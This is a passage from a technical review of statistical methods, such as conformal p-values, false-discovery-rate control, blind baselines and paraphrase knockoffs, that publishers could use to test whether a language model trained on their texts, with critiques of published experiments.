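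Liu and colleagues try to recover the lost power by looking only at the edge, where p equals 1. Their method, PTDI, estimates the density of the p-values at that point, which equals the share of non-members if no members have p-values there. It gives each p-value t the weight

(1/b + 1) × t^(1/b)

and averages the weights over all candidates. The bandwidth b controls how far from the edge the method looks. With b = 0.1, a p-value of 1 has a weight of 11, one of 0.9 has a weight of 3.8, and one of 0.5 has a weight of 0.01.

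Even this average includes some p-values away from the edge, where there are more members. PTDI therefore calculates it for two bandwidths and extrapolates towards a bandwidth of zero. If the bandwidths are b and 2b, the estimate is

2 × (average for b) − (average for 2b)

For averages of 0.66 and 0.72, this gives 0.60. The extrapolation removes the part of the error proportional to the bandwidth. PTDI then multiplies the p-values by 0.60 and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

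The theorem for PTDI guarantees that the FDR is at most the target only in the limit of infinitely many candidates, so it gives no bound for 300 films or 10,000 articles. With finitely many candidates, the estimated share of non-members may be too low, which makes the list of suspected records too long. The proof also assumes that the p-values are independent draws from a smooth distribution, but p-values from one finite calibration set are neither independent nor continuous.

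Liu and colleagues measured the estimate's accuracy for GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model, on a collection of arXiv papers. When Min-K% was the score and 10% of the candidates were members, the root-mean-square error was about 14 percentage points. If the method overestimated the share of members by that much, it would multiply the p-values by 0.76 instead of 0.90. With a 10% target, the bound on the false discovery rate would then be 0.90 × 10%/0.76, or 11.8%. The error was much smaller when most candidates were members.

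Bates and colleagues prove a result for Storey's estimate that doesn't have this limitation. With conformal p-values and continuous scores, the procedure keeps the FDR within the target for any number of candidates, provided that λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). A publisher that needs a bound for its actual list can therefore use Storey's estimate and accept a shorter list. With other PRDS p-values, Storey's correction can fail.

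If the auditor also has some known members, PTDI can estimate the share of non-members among the candidates from average scores. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 for known members, 3.0 for known non-members and 2.6 for the candidates. The candidates' average lies 60% of the way from the members' to the non-members', so about 60% of the candidates are non-members. This method increased power in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it works only if the known members resemble the members among the candidates, and its theorem is again asymptotic.

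### What the PTDI experiments measured

On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, Liu and colleagues measured an average FDR of 4.94% for Pythia-1.4B over 1,000 repetitions, against a target of 5%. In each repetition, they split the collection at random, used the non-members in one half for calibration and took the candidates from the other half. The random split made the calibration non-members exchangeable with the non-members among the candidates, which is the procedure's main assumption. The result shows that the procedure works when this assumption holds, but not that a publisher's known non-members would meet it. Another limitation is that members and non-members in WikiMIA come from different years.

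The largest gain in power that Liu and colleagues highlight was on the same collection, where scaling the p-values for GPT-NeoX-20B and Min-K% raised the share of members that were listed from 52% to 86%. But the target false discovery rate was 50%, which allows half of the list to be wrong. The candidates were 460 members and 398 non-members. The publisher could therefore have met the target without running a test, because a list of all 858 would have contained every member and been 46% wrong.

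At a target of 10%, the lists were very short. Across three language models, the procedure with Min-K% found the following shares of the members:

| Method | Members found at a 10% target |
|---|---|
| Plain Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| With Storey's estimate | 2.0% to 3.5% |
| PTDI | 2.5% to 5.9% |

The other two scores in the comparison, perplexity and a form of entropy, found even fewer members. PTDI found more members than the alternatives in every case, but even its best result, 5.9%, was only about 27 of the 460 members.

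### How much a reliable list finds

Niu and colleagues apply the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to their document p-values. Their bound holds for any number of documents. If the scores are only nearly exchangeable, it rises by the total variation distance δ, as for a single p-value:

FDR ≤ q × m₀/m + δ

where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real joint distribution of the scores and an ideal exchangeable one give to the same event. With a target of 10% and a δ of 0.05, the FDR could be as high as 15%.

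This is a useful way to express the effect of a poor calibration set, but δ is hard to keep small because it covers all the scores together, and slight differences add up. If 100 independent documents each differ from the ideal by 0.01, δ can be as large as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63, which makes the bound almost useless. An auditor also cannot calculate δ, because that requires knowing how the unused candidates score.

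Niu and colleagues tested the procedure at a target of 10% on collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents, with 1,000 random collections for each setting. They used the same models and the same three kinds of document as in their single-document tests.

| Documents | Use in training | Members found, half of candidates members | Members found, all candidates members |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Pre-training | Under 10% | About 11% to 13% |
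| Cosmopedia texts | Ten passes of fine-tuning | Under a third | Under a third |
| Medical answers | Two passes of fine-tuning | About 75% | Over 90% |

The measured FDR stayed below 10% in these main experiments. They used one fixed calibration set for each kind of document, so they do not show how much the FDR would vary between calibration sets.

Going by the arXiv result, if a developer had used all 100 papers in a publisher's collection, the list would include only about a dozen. The procedure found a larger share of members in smaller collections, probably because the p-value limits are less strict there. For a list with a single entry, that entry's p-value must be at most 0.0033 with 30 candidates, but at most 0.001 with 100.

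At an FPR of 1%, the audit detected about 15% of both the arXiv papers and the Cosmopedia texts, yet the procedure can list far more of the Cosmopedia texts because the cut-off rises with the length of the list. With a target of 10%, the cut-off is 1.2% if the list names 12% of the candidates and 3% if it names 30%. Relaxing the FPR from 1% to 5% raised detection to 39% on Cosmopedia but only to 23% on arXiv. As the Cosmopedia list grows, the higher cut-off therefore admits more texts, while the arXiv list soon stops growing. The audit detected 53% of the medical answers at an FPR of 1%, so that list is long from the start and its cut-off is high.

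Niu and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because of training exposure. Pre-training may use a document in only a few parameter updates, while fine-tuning repeats a smaller set of documents and leaves a stronger trace. This fits Banaei and colleagues' finding that the trace grows with the number of copies. Greater exposure can explain why the fine-tuning data were easier to detect than the arXiv papers, but in both fine-tuning audits the researchers could also compare the model with its earlier version, which they did not do for the arXiv papers.

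The audit found far more of the medical answers than of the Cosmopedia texts, even though training covered the medical answers only twice and the Cosmopedia texts ten times, so exposure does not explain the difference between the two fine-tuning experiments. The experiments also differed in the model, the number of training documents and the kind of text. Cosmopedia is machine-written and may be so predictable that training on it changes the loss very little. Niu and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so their results cannot show which one mattered.

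## Whether the known non-members are a fair comparison

The error bounds for conformal p-values hold only if the scores of the known non-members are exchangeable with the scores of the candidates that the developer did not train on. A publisher must therefore show both that its calibration articles were never in the training data and that candidate articles not used in training would tend to score like them.

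Suppose the publisher wants to audit articles from 2019 and calibrates on articles that it published after the developer finished the model. The new articles have an average loss of 3.0. Unused articles from 2019 have an average loss of 2.8, because the model learned about the same events from other websites. Losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 2.535 flags 1% of the new articles but 9.2% of the unused old ones. Calibrating on more new articles would make the threshold estimate more precise, but it would not correct the high false-positive rate on the old articles.

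*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter condition that is easier to check. Someone who sees only a record's text should do no better than chance at guessing which group it came from. If the texts meet this condition, guessing from the scores of a model trained on neither group would also do no better than chance. The converse is false, because the two groups of texts can differ in ways that don't affect the loss.

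### Newer texts and blind baselines

The easiest non-members to find are texts written after the developer stopped collecting data, and both Liu and colleagues and Niu and colleagues suggest using them. But these newer texts mention later events, which adds to the differences in subject and wording that Zhang and colleagues object to.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how easily such differences give the answer away. They took eight collections that researchers had used to test attacks, and tried to separate members from non-members without querying any model. They used three "blind" methods:

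- **Dates.** Extract the dates or citation years in a text, and guess that it is a member if none is later than a chosen limit.
- **Bag of words.** Train a classifier on the words that appear in 80% of the texts, ignoring their order, and test it on the other 20%.
- **Rare phrases.** Find words or short strings that are far more common among members, and flag any new text that contains one.

On a fair test set, all three would do no better than guessing. Instead they beat the best published attack on every collection:

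| Collection | Measure | Best published attack | Best blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month on each side of the cutoff | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
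| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later was enough to detect 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

Members and non-members also differed in ways unrelated to dates. LAION-MI's creators had translated the non-members' captions into English, filtered the images, and chosen a subset in which the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues still found stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces almost only among the members, because the translation software rarely or never produced them. The Gutenberg members and non-members came from the same publication years, but the site had changed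 its standard preface between the two collections, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html". Using only the books' text, Das and colleagues still detected 16.6% of members at a 1% FPR.

Some of the margins in the table are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg and one-month arXiv collections because they were not public. The blind classifiers also had an advantage over scores such as Min-K%, because they were trained on labelled examples of both groups. The published attacks may therefore have detected more than dates and formatting, but we cannot determine how much more, if anything, from their results on these collections.

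*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with a bag-of-words classifier on six collections that more than ten papers had used. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* still used WikiMIA and a 2024 update that probably has the same flaw, explaining that closed OpenAI models leave few alternatives. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes the same bias in tests on models that handle images and text, and *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* found that it was still a recurring pattern in November 2026.

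### Official held-out splits

Some developers of open models set aside part of their data before training, which gives researchers non-members from the same source and period as the members. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used the Pile's official split to test five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any of the seven sources except GitHub code, where the AUC reached 0.72. On Wikipedia text, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.516 against the largest model. Duan and colleagues also compared the members with texts written after the Pile's cutoff, and the attacks improved as the gap in time grew. This is more direct evidence that membership scores respond to a text's age than the blind baselines provide.

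Removing duplicates from only one side can make even an official split unfair. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of two nearly identical copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both are in the training part, but keeps both if they are in the held-out part, because the usual check compares held-out documents only with the training data. On some filtered splits of the Pile, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 at telling the two sides apart. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids the problem, but nobody can do that once the model exists.

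Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so texts the model had already processed came from the same distribution as those it had not yet reached. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, and six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. No attack did significantly better than guessing. With 1,000 test texts of each kind, the standard error of each AUC was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal.

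*OLMo-Detect* matched members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, which brought the average blind AUC down to 0.50, the same as guessing. The best of 18 attacks still had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were by far the easiest texts to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUCs of some attacks by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between the best attack and guessing.

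The 0.68 figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, but they did not apply the same limit to members' overlap with the rest of the training data. Members could therefore contain more passages that are widely copied, and a bag-of-words check might not detect this difference because it ignores word order.

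A publisher can calibrate on an official split only if the developer released one and the split covers the same kind of article as the candidates. Closed commercial models usually have no such split.

### Why error control on WikiMIA does not carry over

Liu and colleagues kept the false discovery rate of their lists within its target on WikiMIA, but this is little evidence that the rate would stay within target in an audit of old articles. WikiMIA contains old texts that the model probably trained on and new texts that it cannot have trained on. The false positives in an audit of old articles would all be old texts that the model did not train on, and WikiMIA has no known examples of these.

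The experiment drew its calibration records and its non-member candidates at random from the same new texts, so the error rate would have been correct however much old and new texts differed. The age gap can also make the audit look more powerful than it is, since members may have a lower loss simply because they are older.

If the publisher copied the WikiMIA experiment with its own new articles, the false discovery rate would stay within a 10% target. But if it used the same new articles to calibrate an audit of 1,000 articles from 2019, none of which the developer had used, the result would be very different. With the invented 2019 losses and a large calibration set, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would typically list around 80 of the 1,000 articles, all of them false positives.

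### Texts from just around the cutoff

An auditor can reduce the age gap by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. Meeus and colleagues did this for OpenLLaMA, an open language model, using arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Their best attack then detected only 2.5% of members at a 1% FPR. The two months' papers still differed somewhat. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain "GPT-4", a model OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a submission deadline that month.

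Zhang and colleagues accept that a narrow window reduces the mismatch, but raise three objections to it:

- **Limited scope.** The comparison covers only candidates published just before the cutoff. A publisher cannot use it for an article from 2019.
- **Unreliable cutoff dates.** A developer may update a model without changing the official date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material.
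- **Low power.** The developer may have last copied the publisher's website long before the official cutoff. None of the articles in the window would then be members, even if the developer used thousands of older ones. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have seen several copies.

There is good evidence that reported cutoffs are unreliable. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated cutoffs for individual sources by testing which version of a source a model knew best. The estimates often differed drastically from the developer's reported date and varied between sources within one model. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead asks models about dated events. Grok-4's answers stayed accurate for events from 2021 until late 2024, when its refusals rose sharply. This helps date the model's knowledge in general, but a publisher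 needs to know when the developer last collected articles from the publisher's site.

A wrong cutoff date does not usually make false accusations more likely. If some supposed non-members were in the training data, they tend to score more like members, which raises the p-values of unused candidates. The audit then loses power, but its false-positive rate should stay within the limit. The objections about scope and power are more serious, because even when the test is fair, the publisher may have little reason to suspect the articles it can test.

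Meeus and colleagues also propose borrowing from regression discontinuity design, which estimates the effect of a rule that applies on one side of a boundary. The auditor would plot scores against publication date and look for a sudden jump at the cutoff. A gradual change in topics would not produce a jump. However, the method needs a sharp, known cutoff and cannot identify individual members.

### Private holdings and commissioned texts

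A publisher may also have unreleased texts, such as internal documents or drafts. Any from 2019 would avoid the age gap. Zhang and colleagues object that a published article is usually more complete and better edited than its drafts, so a model might find it more predictable without having trained on it.

Their other objection would apply even if the published version were chosen at random from the drafts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its data but keeps the fan pages, reviews and encyclopaedia articles. The published text will still be more predictable to the model than a version about Leo Osborne, because publication changed the rest of the web in a way that no unpublished draft did. The problem is greatest for famous works and may be negligible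 for a routine harbour notice.

Benchmark makers can also commission a second set of questions. GSM1k contains 1,000 school arithmetic problems written to match an older benchmark, GSM8K, in the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Braun considers this an approximate solution, since the two sets may differ in some way that nobody thought to match. It would be better to hold back a random part of a benchmark when first publishing it. The held-back questions would then resemble the published ones by design, although online discussion of the published questions could still affect the model.

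### What a mismatch can cost

The theorem that Niu and colleagues prove for imperfect calibration sets puts a limit on the damage. Each of their error bounds, whether for one document, a list or a whole collection, rises by at most δ, the total variation distance between the real joint distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one. For one document tested at level α,

false-positive rate ≤ α + δ

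If unused old articles have a loss only 0.02 lower than the new ones, a tenth of a standard deviation, then δ for a single candidate is about 4%. The bound for a test at 1% rises to 5%, while the actual false-positive rate is 1.3%. With the original difference of 0.2, δ is 38% and the bound is 39%, while the actual rate is 9.2%. The theorem's bound is valid but often very loose, because it has to hold even when the whole mismatch adds to the false positives.

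In Niu and colleagues' audit of medical answers, a calibration set made up mostly of long answers pushed the false discovery rate above its 10% target in collections where only 10% of the records were members. This is probably because the procedure leaves the smallest margin below the target when members are rare. The size of the calibration set mattered less, since 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 records gave similar results over much of the range tested.

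### Testing for a mismatch

An auditor can train a blind classifier to separate the calibration records from the candidates. If it succeeds, the texts in the two groups differ, and the auditor has to explain why. On WikiMIA, for example, Braun's classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 86%.

A classifier's failure to tell the two groups apart is weaker evidence than a success would be. With 100 records in each group, an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 is compatible with chance, so the classifier may fail only because the calibration set is small. It may also miss differences that affect only a few unusual records, as in LAION-MI, and those records can determine the false-positive rate at a strict threshold.

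The candidates also include an unknown number of members. If the developer selected mainly long articles for training, a classifier might separate the candidates from the calibration set even though the unused candidates match it. The test can therefore indicate a mismatch that doesn't exist, as well as miss a real one.

Another check is to repeat the audit on a model that did not train on the candidates. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables, and counts only the audited model's additional accuracy as evidence of training. If the audit also classifies a publisher's old articles as members when run on a model that never trained on them, the calibration set is clearly at fault. If it doesn't, the result is reassuring, but the second model may have learned less about 2019 for other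 reasons. The publisher also has to know what the second model trained on.

### Weighting and sensitivity analysis

If the calibration set has the right kinds of record in the wrong proportions, an auditor can weight them. Each record's weight is the share of its kind among the unused candidates divided by its share in the calibration set. If the candidate has weight w and score s, the p-value becomes

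p = (w + total weight of calibration records scoring at least s) / (w + total weight of all calibration records)

Suppose the calibration set has 900 news reports and 100 opinion columns, while the unused candidates are half reports and half columns. Weighting the calibration set to match gives each report a weight of 0.56 and each column a weight of 5. The 1,000 weighted records are then only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

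Weighting cannot correct for the difference in dates if every calibration article appeared after the cutoff, because there are no articles from earlier years, such as 2019, to give more weight. To set the weights, the auditor also needs to know the mix of articles among the unused candidates, but sees only a pool that includes members. Jin and Candès found that even correct weights can remove the dependence property on which the usual proof for lists relies. Niu and colleagues leave open how to reweight for differences in date or subject while keeping the error guarantees.

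An auditor can instead use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the mismatch would have to be to overturn the result. If an unused candidate is at most G times as likely as a calibration record to have a score in any given range, then G times the p-value is still a valid p-value. For a candidate with a p-value of 0.001, the adjusted value would therefore stay below 0.05 unless G were at least 50. The publisher and the developer could then argue over whether a factor of 50 is plausible.

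The factor often grows as the threshold gets stricter. With the invented losses from 2019, unused old articles are 9 times as likely as new ones to fall below the 1% threshold, but 18 times as likely to fall below the 0.1% threshold. The strictest claims can therefore be the most sensitive to a poor comparison. Sensitivity analysis can show this effect, but it cannot determine how large the mismatch actually is.

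### Nuisance controls

Braun tried to subtract the effect of the mismatch. The method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations to separate suspected benchmark questions from reference questions. It trains a second classifier for the same task on "nuisance" features that cannot reflect the audited model's training, such as character sequences, text length and the scores of an independent model. The excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the second classifier's accuracy.

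In simulations without contamination, a test based on this difference gave false positives 3% to 99% of the time, depending on how many nuisance features the analyst included. Braun therefore replaced it with a test of how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The new test also compares two halves of the reference set with each other to estimate the pattern that ordinary differences between texts would produce.

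On real models, the protocol gave no verdict for WikiMIA because the blind classifier had already separated the two groups. It found no evidence of membership for two Pile sources, where blind accuracy was between 49% and 52%. The fairest test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random part of a benchmark, with 7 or 50 copies of each question. One of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction, which varied more than the statistic did under the null hypothesis.

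A positive result from this method would show only that the probe detected something beyond the nuisance features the analyst listed. An unlisted feature could still explain the result. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on closed models. So far, its most useful part for an auditor is the initial blind check, which stopped the analysis on WikiMIA, where a difference in dates could have been mistaken for evidence of training.

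## Machine-made comparison texts

A publisher with no fair set of known non-members can use a language model to write comparison texts. For each article from 2019, the model writes a counterpart on the same subject. The developer cannot have trained on the counterpart, because it did not exist when the audited model was trained. The publisher then checks whether the audited model shows stronger signs of having trained on the original than on the counterpart. Both versions describe the same events, so the age gap largely disappears. But the comparison is fair only if a model that never trained on the article would respond the same way to the human and machine texts.

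### Knockoffs

The statistical form of this idea comes from variable selection, where researchers measure many variables and want to know which are related to an outcome. In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) used it to look for HIV mutations associated with drug resistance. For each real variable, they constructed an artificial one, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect of its own on the outcome. If an analysis selects many knockoffs, it is probably selecting many irrelevant real variables too.

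The original method assumes a linear relationship between the variables and the outcome. *Panning for Gold* (2016) drops that assumption but requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables. The knockoffs then have to meet two conditions. The analyst must make them without looking at the outcome, and exchanging any of the variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. With variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and knockoffs K₁, K₂, K₃, for example, this swap condition requires that

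(X₁, K₂, K₃, K₁, X₂, X₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, K₁, K₂, K₃)

The analyst gives each variable and each knockoff a score for its importance, and subtracts:

W = score of the original − score of its knockoff

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) explains that swapping the scores of an irrelevant variable and its knockoff doesn't change their joint distribution, so W, the statistic that compares the two scores, is as likely to be positive as negative. In a membership audit, the variables are the candidate texts, the outcome is the trained model, and an irrelevant variable is a non-member.

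### Counting the negative values

An auditor who lists every text with a W of at least t will include some non-members, and cannot see which they are. But about as many non-members should have a W of −t or less. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates the number of false entries:

estimated false share = (1 + number of texts with W ≤ −t) / (number of texts with W ≥ t)

A member with a strongly negative W only makes the estimate more conservative. The procedure uses the smallest t at which the estimate is at or below the target. Barber and Candès prove that, in their setting, this keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below the target for any number of variables. That result requires the added 1, which matters most when the list is short.

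Here are twelve invented values for a publisher with a target of 20%. In each row, t is the absolute value of W.

| W | Texts with W ≥ t | Texts with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 6.8 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 6.1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 5.2 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| −4.4 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 4.0 | 6 | 1 | 33% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 1 | 29% |
| 2.9 | 8 | 1 | 25% |
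| 2.2 | 9 | 1 | 22% |
| 1.6 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| −0.7 | 10 | 2 | 30% |

As the threshold falls, the estimate first reaches 20% at 5.2, rises because of the article at −4.4, and returns to 20% at 1.6. The publisher therefore lists all ten articles with positive values. With a target of 10% it could not list any, because the estimate cannot fall to 10% until the list has ten entries, even if there are no strongly negative values.

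The publisher needed no known non-members for any of this. The negative values did the work of a calibration set.

### Paraphrases as knockoffs

Hu and colleagues brought knockoffs to language models with a method called KTD. It needs the model's weights, and works as follows:

1. A small language model, tuned on paraphrases from ChatGPT, rewrites each candidate text ten times.
2. For the original and each paraphrase, the auditor computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the audited model's parameters. The length of this vector, the gradient norm, shows how strongly one more training step on the text would change the model. It should be small for a text the model has already learned, so the score is minus the norm.
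3. W is the original's score minus the average score of its ten paraphrases. If the original has a norm of 30 and the paraphrases average 42, W is 12.
4. The auditor applies the threshold rule to these values.

The FDR bound requires the W values of non-members to be independent of one another and symmetric around zero. Hu and colleagues assume the independence and derive the symmetry from the swap condition. The derivation is sound for a single paraphrase, but for ten, they treat the signs of the ten differences as independent even though every difference involves the same original text.

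The bound can fail even when the eleven versions of an unused text are perfectly interchangeable. Suppose that one version, chosen at random, scores 11 and the other ten score 0. One time in eleven, the original scores 11 and W is 11. Otherwise one of the paraphrases scores 11, the average of the paraphrases is 1.1, and W is −1.1. W is never −11, so counting strongly negative values would miss all of the false entries with a W of 11.

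Gimenez and Zou (2018), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, had already worked out a valid rule for several knockoffs. It lists a variable only if the original scores higher than all its copies by a large enough margin. To estimate the number of false entries, it counts the cases in which a copy wins by that margin and divides by the number of copies. In the example, a copy wins ten times as often as the original, so dividing by ten gives the right estimate. The rule also allows shorter lists, down to a single entry with ten copies and a target of 10%. But the original and its ten copies must all be interchangeable, so two paraphrases would have to resemble each other in the same way that each resembles the original. Ten separate rewrites of one text may well not meet this condition.

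### What KTD achieved

Hu and colleagues tested KTD on the same fine-tuned models as the tuned thresholds, after three passes over the data, or ten for GPT-2. At a target of 10%, they measured these false discovery rates:

| Collection | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| XSum | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC Real Time | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Seven of the nine rates are above the target. Three exceed it by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance, but the other four are about twice the target. KTD still found most of the members, with a power of at least 87% everywhere except GPT-2 on BBC Real Time, where it was 35%.

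Hu and colleagues read these results more favourably, writing that KTD effectively controls the FDR on XSum and BBC Real Time and that on WikiMIA the rate stays within the target plus a small constant. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 23.8% for GPT-2 on XSum, and the "small constant" on WikiMIA was between 9 and 13 percentage points at this target. Liu and colleagues later ran KTD on WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B at a target of 5% and measured an FDR of 13.1%. They also found that KTD missed some targets on XSum.

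The averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues also tested the ordinary version with one paraphrase, which avoids the problem of the shared original, and its FDR still exceeded 10% in seven of the nine cases, by up to 10.7 points. In an appendix, they attribute this to the paraphrases not being perfectly swappable with the originals. To test this, they selected non-members with more symmetric W values, and the FDR stayed much closer to its target, even for targets below 10%. So the threshold rule works when symmetry holds. But they acknowledge that selecting this subset required membership labels, which an auditor does not have.

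More paraphrases would not solve the problem either, because they only make the paraphrases' average score more precise. The original still has just one score, and any systematic difference between human text and paraphrases remains. Hu and colleagues prove that the power approaches 100% and the FDR approaches zero as the number of paraphrases grows, but their proof lets the variance of W shrink towards zero, which extra paraphrases alone would not ensure.

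### Why machine text is a poor control

Language models generate text by choosing words they assign a high probability, and many membership scores treat high probability as evidence of training. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested how this affects the loss score on GPT-Neo 2.7B. They gave other language models the first 30 tokens of Wikipedia texts that GPT-Neo had not trained on and had them write the rest. The loss separated training data from human-written non-members with an AUC of 0.66. When continuations by Llama 3.1 served as the non-members, the AUC fell to 0.20, so the machine texts usually looked more like training data than the real training data did. With continuations by GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.39.

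But by one score in the same experiment, the machine texts looked much less like training data than the human non-members did. This score divides the loss by the text's length after compression, and its AUC rose from 0.62 against human non-members to 0.96 against continuations by Llama 2.

These were continuations rather than paraphrases, but the direction of any such gap affects which errors an audit makes. If counterparts look more familiar than unused originals, non-members tend to have negative W values, and the auditor misses members. If they look less familiar, non-members tend to have positive values, and the auditor makes too many accusations. KTD's excess of false entries suggests the second problem. Hu and colleagues sampled their paraphrases at a temperature of 1.9, which makes unlikely words more common and may have made the paraphrases harder to predict than the originals. They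 did not test whether a lower temperature would help.

A slight gap is enough to make the estimate too low. Suppose the W values of non-members follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 instead of zero and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1, false entries are 1.8 times as common as the negative values used to estimate their number. The ratio rises to 2.6 at a threshold of 2 and 3.7 at a threshold of 3. This fits the results of Hu and colleagues, who found control hardest at low targets, which need high thresholds.

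Barber and colleagues prove that the FDR rises in proportion to the error in the distribution used to make the knockoffs, so a nearly perfect paraphraser would raise it only slightly. Their example is genetics, where researchers have good models of how variants occur together and many genomes to fit them to. Nobody has a comparable model of how a particular newspaper might have worded a story. A paraphrase, like an unpublished draft, also cannot reproduce the effects of publication on the rest of the web.

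Liu and colleagues instead used KTD's W as an ordinary membership score and ranked each candidate's W among those of known non-members. The FDR then stayed within its target on all three collections, because a gap that affects candidates and calibration texts alike does not change the ranking. Comparing a text with its own paraphrases can still help by correcting for how predictable the text is. But the publisher again needs fair non-members, which the paraphrases were meant to replace.

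### Correcting for the gap

Another approach is to accept that machine text differs from human text and try to measure the difference. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) does this for dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once.

They first show that a comparison with real held-out text can be unreliable. They split one blogger's posts at random and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. Then they tested held-out posts against other held-out posts. The existing test wrongly reported training every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The likely reason is that passages from one post share a subject, so the test had far fewer independent observations than it assumed.

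Their own method generates a partner for each passage:

1. Cut the collection into passages of 32 or 64 tokens, shuffle them, and set some aside.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Llama 3 8B, on the rest, so that it learns the author's style.
3. Split each reserved passage in half, and have the fine-tuned model write a new second half. The real second halves are the suspect set and the generated ones are the comparison set.

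The two texts in each pair follow the same opening words, so they cover the same subjects. The generator's quality matters. A small classifier could tell GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The AUC was 0.52 for the generated second halves.

To remove the remaining gap, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to separate real from generated text, one using only the text and the other also using membership scores from the audited model. They then test whether the second classifier separates the two more clearly than the first on 1,000 new pairs. If it does, they attribute the improvement to the audited model's training. They also constrain the second classifier to use each membership score only in the direction that indicates membership. Without this constraint, it could exploit the scores because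 generated text is often simpler than human text and has a lower loss.

In tests on Pythia-1B with 16 sources from the Pile, the method identified all 16 member collections at the 5% level and flagged none of the 16 non-member collections. A repeat of the test without the correction gave p-values below 0.001 for both members and non-members. With GPT-4 paraphrases in place of the generated halves, the test gave p-values of 1 for both, because the gap hid any trace of training.

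Sixteen correct results are still weak evidence of a low error rate. If the sources were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 17%. Zhao and colleagues write that all the non-members' p-values were above 0.1, but their results include four between 0.06 and 0.09, so a 10% significance threshold would have produced four false positives. In further tests on larger Pythia models, non-member court opinions twice had a p-value of 0.05. The researchers also used different passage lengths for different sources and removed a different share of outliers for each model size. An auditor would have to fix such choices before seeing any results.

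The main assumption is that the text-only classifier detects every difference that the audited model's scores could reveal if the model had not been trained on the collection. This is a demanding assumption for a two-layer network trained on 2,000 short passages. The audited model was trained on far more text, and Naseh and Mireshghallah's results show that its scores alone can detect machine writing. The second classifier might therefore outperform the text-only one even if the developer never used the collection. Larger classifiers did not help in Zhao and colleagues' tests, probably because they had so little training text.

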